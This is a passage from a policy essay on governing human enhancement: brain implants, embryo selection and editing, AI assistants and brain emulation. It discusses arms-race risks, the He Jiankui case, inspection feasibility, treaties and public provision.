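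Official language can make rivals look further ahead than they are. China's 2017 plan for AI includes merging human and machine intelligence. *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that people in China understand this partly as a metaphor for interdependence and partly as building AI that reproduces features of human thinking. An American general who read only the slogan might expect China to field large numbers of soldiers with AI implanted in their brains.

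Such misreadings have driven arms races before. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. *Embodied digital warfare* (Ruppert and Bork-Hüffer, 2025) already describes a growing "arms race" over the human body, and uses the British and German study as its example. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing what their devices can do now as well as what they hope the devices will do. But an army with a real advantage would want to hide it, and an army without one might not want to admit that.

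### Investors and travellers

Private companies may put more pressure on the rules than armies do. DARPA gave two of its six teams nearly $20 million each over four years, according to the McGowan Institute for Regenerative Medicine's *The New Wave of Brain Computer Interface Technology*. Neuralink raised $650 million in a single round in June 2025. ECNS's *China leads the world in invasive BCI products* (2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have backed StairMed, a direct Chinese competitor of Neuralink, and that another Chinese company, NeuroXess, has begun a project to mass-produce implants.

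Investors who pay for factories will want more customers than there are patients. About 300,000 Americans live with a spinal cord injury, while the country has more than 260 million adults. A company could start with paralysed patients and then press regulators to let it sell to everyone else.

Market forecasts can add to the pressure, though some look optimistic. Xinhua cites a forecast that China's BCI market will grow by 17.7% a year to 6.14 billion yuan (about $900 million) in 2028. ECNS reports that it may exceed 120 billion yuan by 2040. That would require growth of about 28% a year for the twelve years after 2028, much faster than the 17.7% forecast for the years before.

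Customers can also avoid strict rules by travelling. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy conceived with a donor's mitochondrial DNA to spare him an inherited disease. US law effectively blocked the procedure, so Zhang's team created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. The FDA told him to stop marketing the technique in 2017, more than a year after the boy was born.

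Someone who travels abroad for an implant will need repairs, updates and perhaps another operation, so doctors at home may find out about it. They are less likely to find out about embryo selection done abroad, because the pregnancy that follows is an ordinary one.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born later. His case is the best available test of whether professional norms and criminal law can stop a determined person.

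Existing norms did not stop He Jiankui from editing embryos for a pregnancy. Scientists widely agreed that it was too early to do this, and Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade it but set no penalty. Several foreign researchers knew something of his plans, and some objected, but nobody alerted the authorities in time. The court that later convicted him found that he had forged ethics documents and deceived the doctors who implanted the embryos, who couldn't tell that the embryos had been edited.

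The public learned of the experiment from MIT Technology Review, which had found documents his team posted in a trial registry. He was planning to publicise the births anyway. Someone who wanted secrecy more than fame might have stayed hidden much longer.

Criminal law did better afterwards. The court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and two colleagues received lesser sentences. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In 2019 the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to create edited babies, but didn't go ahead after Russia's health ministry called it premature. By the end of 2025 nobody had announced another birth from an edited embryo. That suggests punishment and disapproval deter people who work openly, though a secret birth wouldn't show up in the record.

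The gene He chose also shows how hard it is to separate treatment from enhancement. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's study, mice without the gene performed better in cognitive tests, which led some people to speculate that he had accidentally enhanced the children, though nobody has shown that he did.

Several companies have since started work on editing embryos. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. About five months later a San Francisco company called Preventive announced it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease. Its backers include Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates because of American restrictions. Preventive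 says it is doing only preliminary research and won't proceed unless the method proves safe.

Manhattan Genomics, in New York, also says it wants to correct disease-causing mutations. Bootstrap Bio, in California, has reportedly considered Honduras for its first tests and seems more open to enhancement. None of the three had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. So the law had kept the companies out of American clinics, but it hadn't stopped investors from funding the research or companies from looking for somewhere else to use it.

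### What an inspector could see

An agreement between rivals is worth little if neither can check whether the other is keeping it, and some kinds of augmentation are much easier to check than others.

| Route | What an inspector could observe | What would be easy to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | Factories, operations, repairs, and the device itself on a scan | Whether a patient's implant also enhances him |
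| Embryo selection | The number of IVF treatments | Which embryo the parents chose, and why |
| Embryo editing | Unusual new variants, if the family provides DNA | The editing itself, since an edited embryo looks like any other |
| AI assistant | The supplier, its data centres and the models it offers | How far a particular person relies on it |
| Brain emulation | Brain-scanning laboratories and large computers | What the computers are running |

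Implants are the easiest to check. An army that wanted 10,000 enhanced officers would need surgeons, operating theatres, electrodes and years of maintenance. Inspectors could compare the number of devices leaving a factory with the number of registered patients, but they would have much more trouble getting into a military hospital.

Embryo selection is nearly impossible to detect in any one child. If, of ten embryos, parents choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence, that score will average about 1.54 standard deviations above what an inspector would expect from the parents' own genes. But about one unselected child in 16 scores at least that high by chance.

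Groups are easier to check. The average for 20 unselected children would typically fall within about 0.22 standard deviations of the expected value, so an average 1.54 standard deviations above it would be overwhelming evidence of selection. But the inspector would need DNA from all 20 children and their parents, and would have to know roughly which score the clinic had used. Few governments would give foreign inspectors their citizens' genomes, and families could reasonably object even if their government agreed.

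Inspecting the users of AI assistants is unworkable, because an inspector would have to read their conversations to learn how much of their thinking they had handed over to the assistants. It makes more sense to inspect the few companies that supply the most capable systems. That could reveal an update meant to change users' behaviour, but a country could still secretly run its own model on its own computers.

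### Treaties, moratoria, standards and public provision

Annas, Andrews and Isasi published a draft treaty with their warning about a new human species. Countries that joined would have to make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one carrying deliberate inheritable changes. They would also have to supervise fertility clinics, and they couldn't opt out of individual provisions. An inspector could check the laws and the clinics' records, but He Jiankui's forged documents show that a record may prove little. The draft also wouldn't cover embryo selection, which doesn't alter genes.

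Getting countries to join a treaty would be difficult even where they mostly agree. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning babies, which hardly any government wanted to allow. The negotiations failed because countries disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well, and in 2005 the UN settled for a nonbinding declaration. Europe's Oviedo Convention already forbids inheritable genetic changes, but Britain and Germany never signed it. With a treaty on enhancement, the countries keenest to enhance their people would also have the least reason to join.

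A moratorium on enhancement alone would be easier to accept because patients could still get treatment. But according to the UK Ministry of Defence's study, today's rehabilitation tools will become enhancements. An inspector could scan a healthy pilot and find a forbidden implant, but couldn't easily prove that a veteran's treatment for memory loss was also meant to make him a better analyst. And a country with the hospitals to give memory implants to 10,000 patients a year could probably give them to 10,000 healthy officers within a year of leaving the agreement. The moratorium would work best if rivals could detect the switch from patients to officers and respond before the operations were finished.

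Device standards have a better chance of surviving rivalry, because companies have to meet them to sell their products. Inspectors can buy an implant and test its encryption, or check whether it keeps the required log. ChinaTechNews' *China Is Quietly Building The Ultimate Rulebook For Brain Implants* (2026) describes a Chinese standard, due to take effect in September 2027, that covers how developers collect, label, store and access brain data. Rivalry might help this standard spread, because Chinese companies would gain an advantage abroad if other countries adopted it.

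Such standards cover a device's quality but don't limit how much it may change its user. The *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), from China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, leave a similar gap. Their section on enhancement covers only devices that stay outside the body, so it gives no specific guidance on enhancing healthy people with implants. A military device that nobody sells could also escape the quality standards.

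Public provision would give everyone access to an enhancement that the rich would otherwise get first. Israel already pays for IVF until a woman under 45 has two children, so a government could plausibly pay for embryo selection too. An inspector could check budgets, waiting lists and the incomes of the people treated. Public provision would do more than a ban to prevent a small enhanced elite if most people wanted the enhancement.

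But public provision could worsen rivalry between countries. A neighbour might see free enhancement for millions of citizens as preparation for war. If it expects a large enough shift in power, there can be a commitment problem: even a government with no hostile intent may be unable to promise credibly that it won't use its new power later. The government could offer the same enhancement to its neighbour's citizens or publish its methods, but either would give up the advantage that may have persuaded voters to pay for the programme.

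### Whether slow biological change is easier to govern than AI

People who prefer biological enhancement to AI argue that it is slow enough for governments to correct mistakes. A parliament could watch the first enhanced children grow up before allowing a second group. A company can also run thousands of copies of an AI model, but it can't copy an enhanced person. Prices would have time to fall while the enhancement spread, which might keep power from concentrating among a few people.

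Critics reply that slower change brings many of the same problems, such as inequality and rivalry between countries. They could add that slow change isn't always visible. The most capable AI systems need enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count, but an inspector visiting a fertility clinic couldn't see whether it was helping to produce enhanced children. A government can also order a company to delete a dangerous model, but an enhanced child has the same right to live and work as anyone else.

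A slow programme also needs rules that last. Twenty-five years is more than six American presidential terms, and a new government could remove the programme's safeguards, or abandon the programme before the first children reached university.

The case for biological enhancement depends on AI development slowing or stopping, on change staying gradual, and on rivals being able to see that change. Embryo selection could be both gradual and visible if conducted openly, but would only be gradual if conducted in secret. The case that AI is easier to govern depends on dangerous systems continuing to need large data centres. Inspectors could no longer rely on that need if Benson-Tilsen is right that small projects on ordinary computers could produce new ways to build AI.

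Neither argument is very reassuring about merger with AI, which is neither slow nor easy to see. Any rule that kept merged people predictable would have to govern the AI as well.
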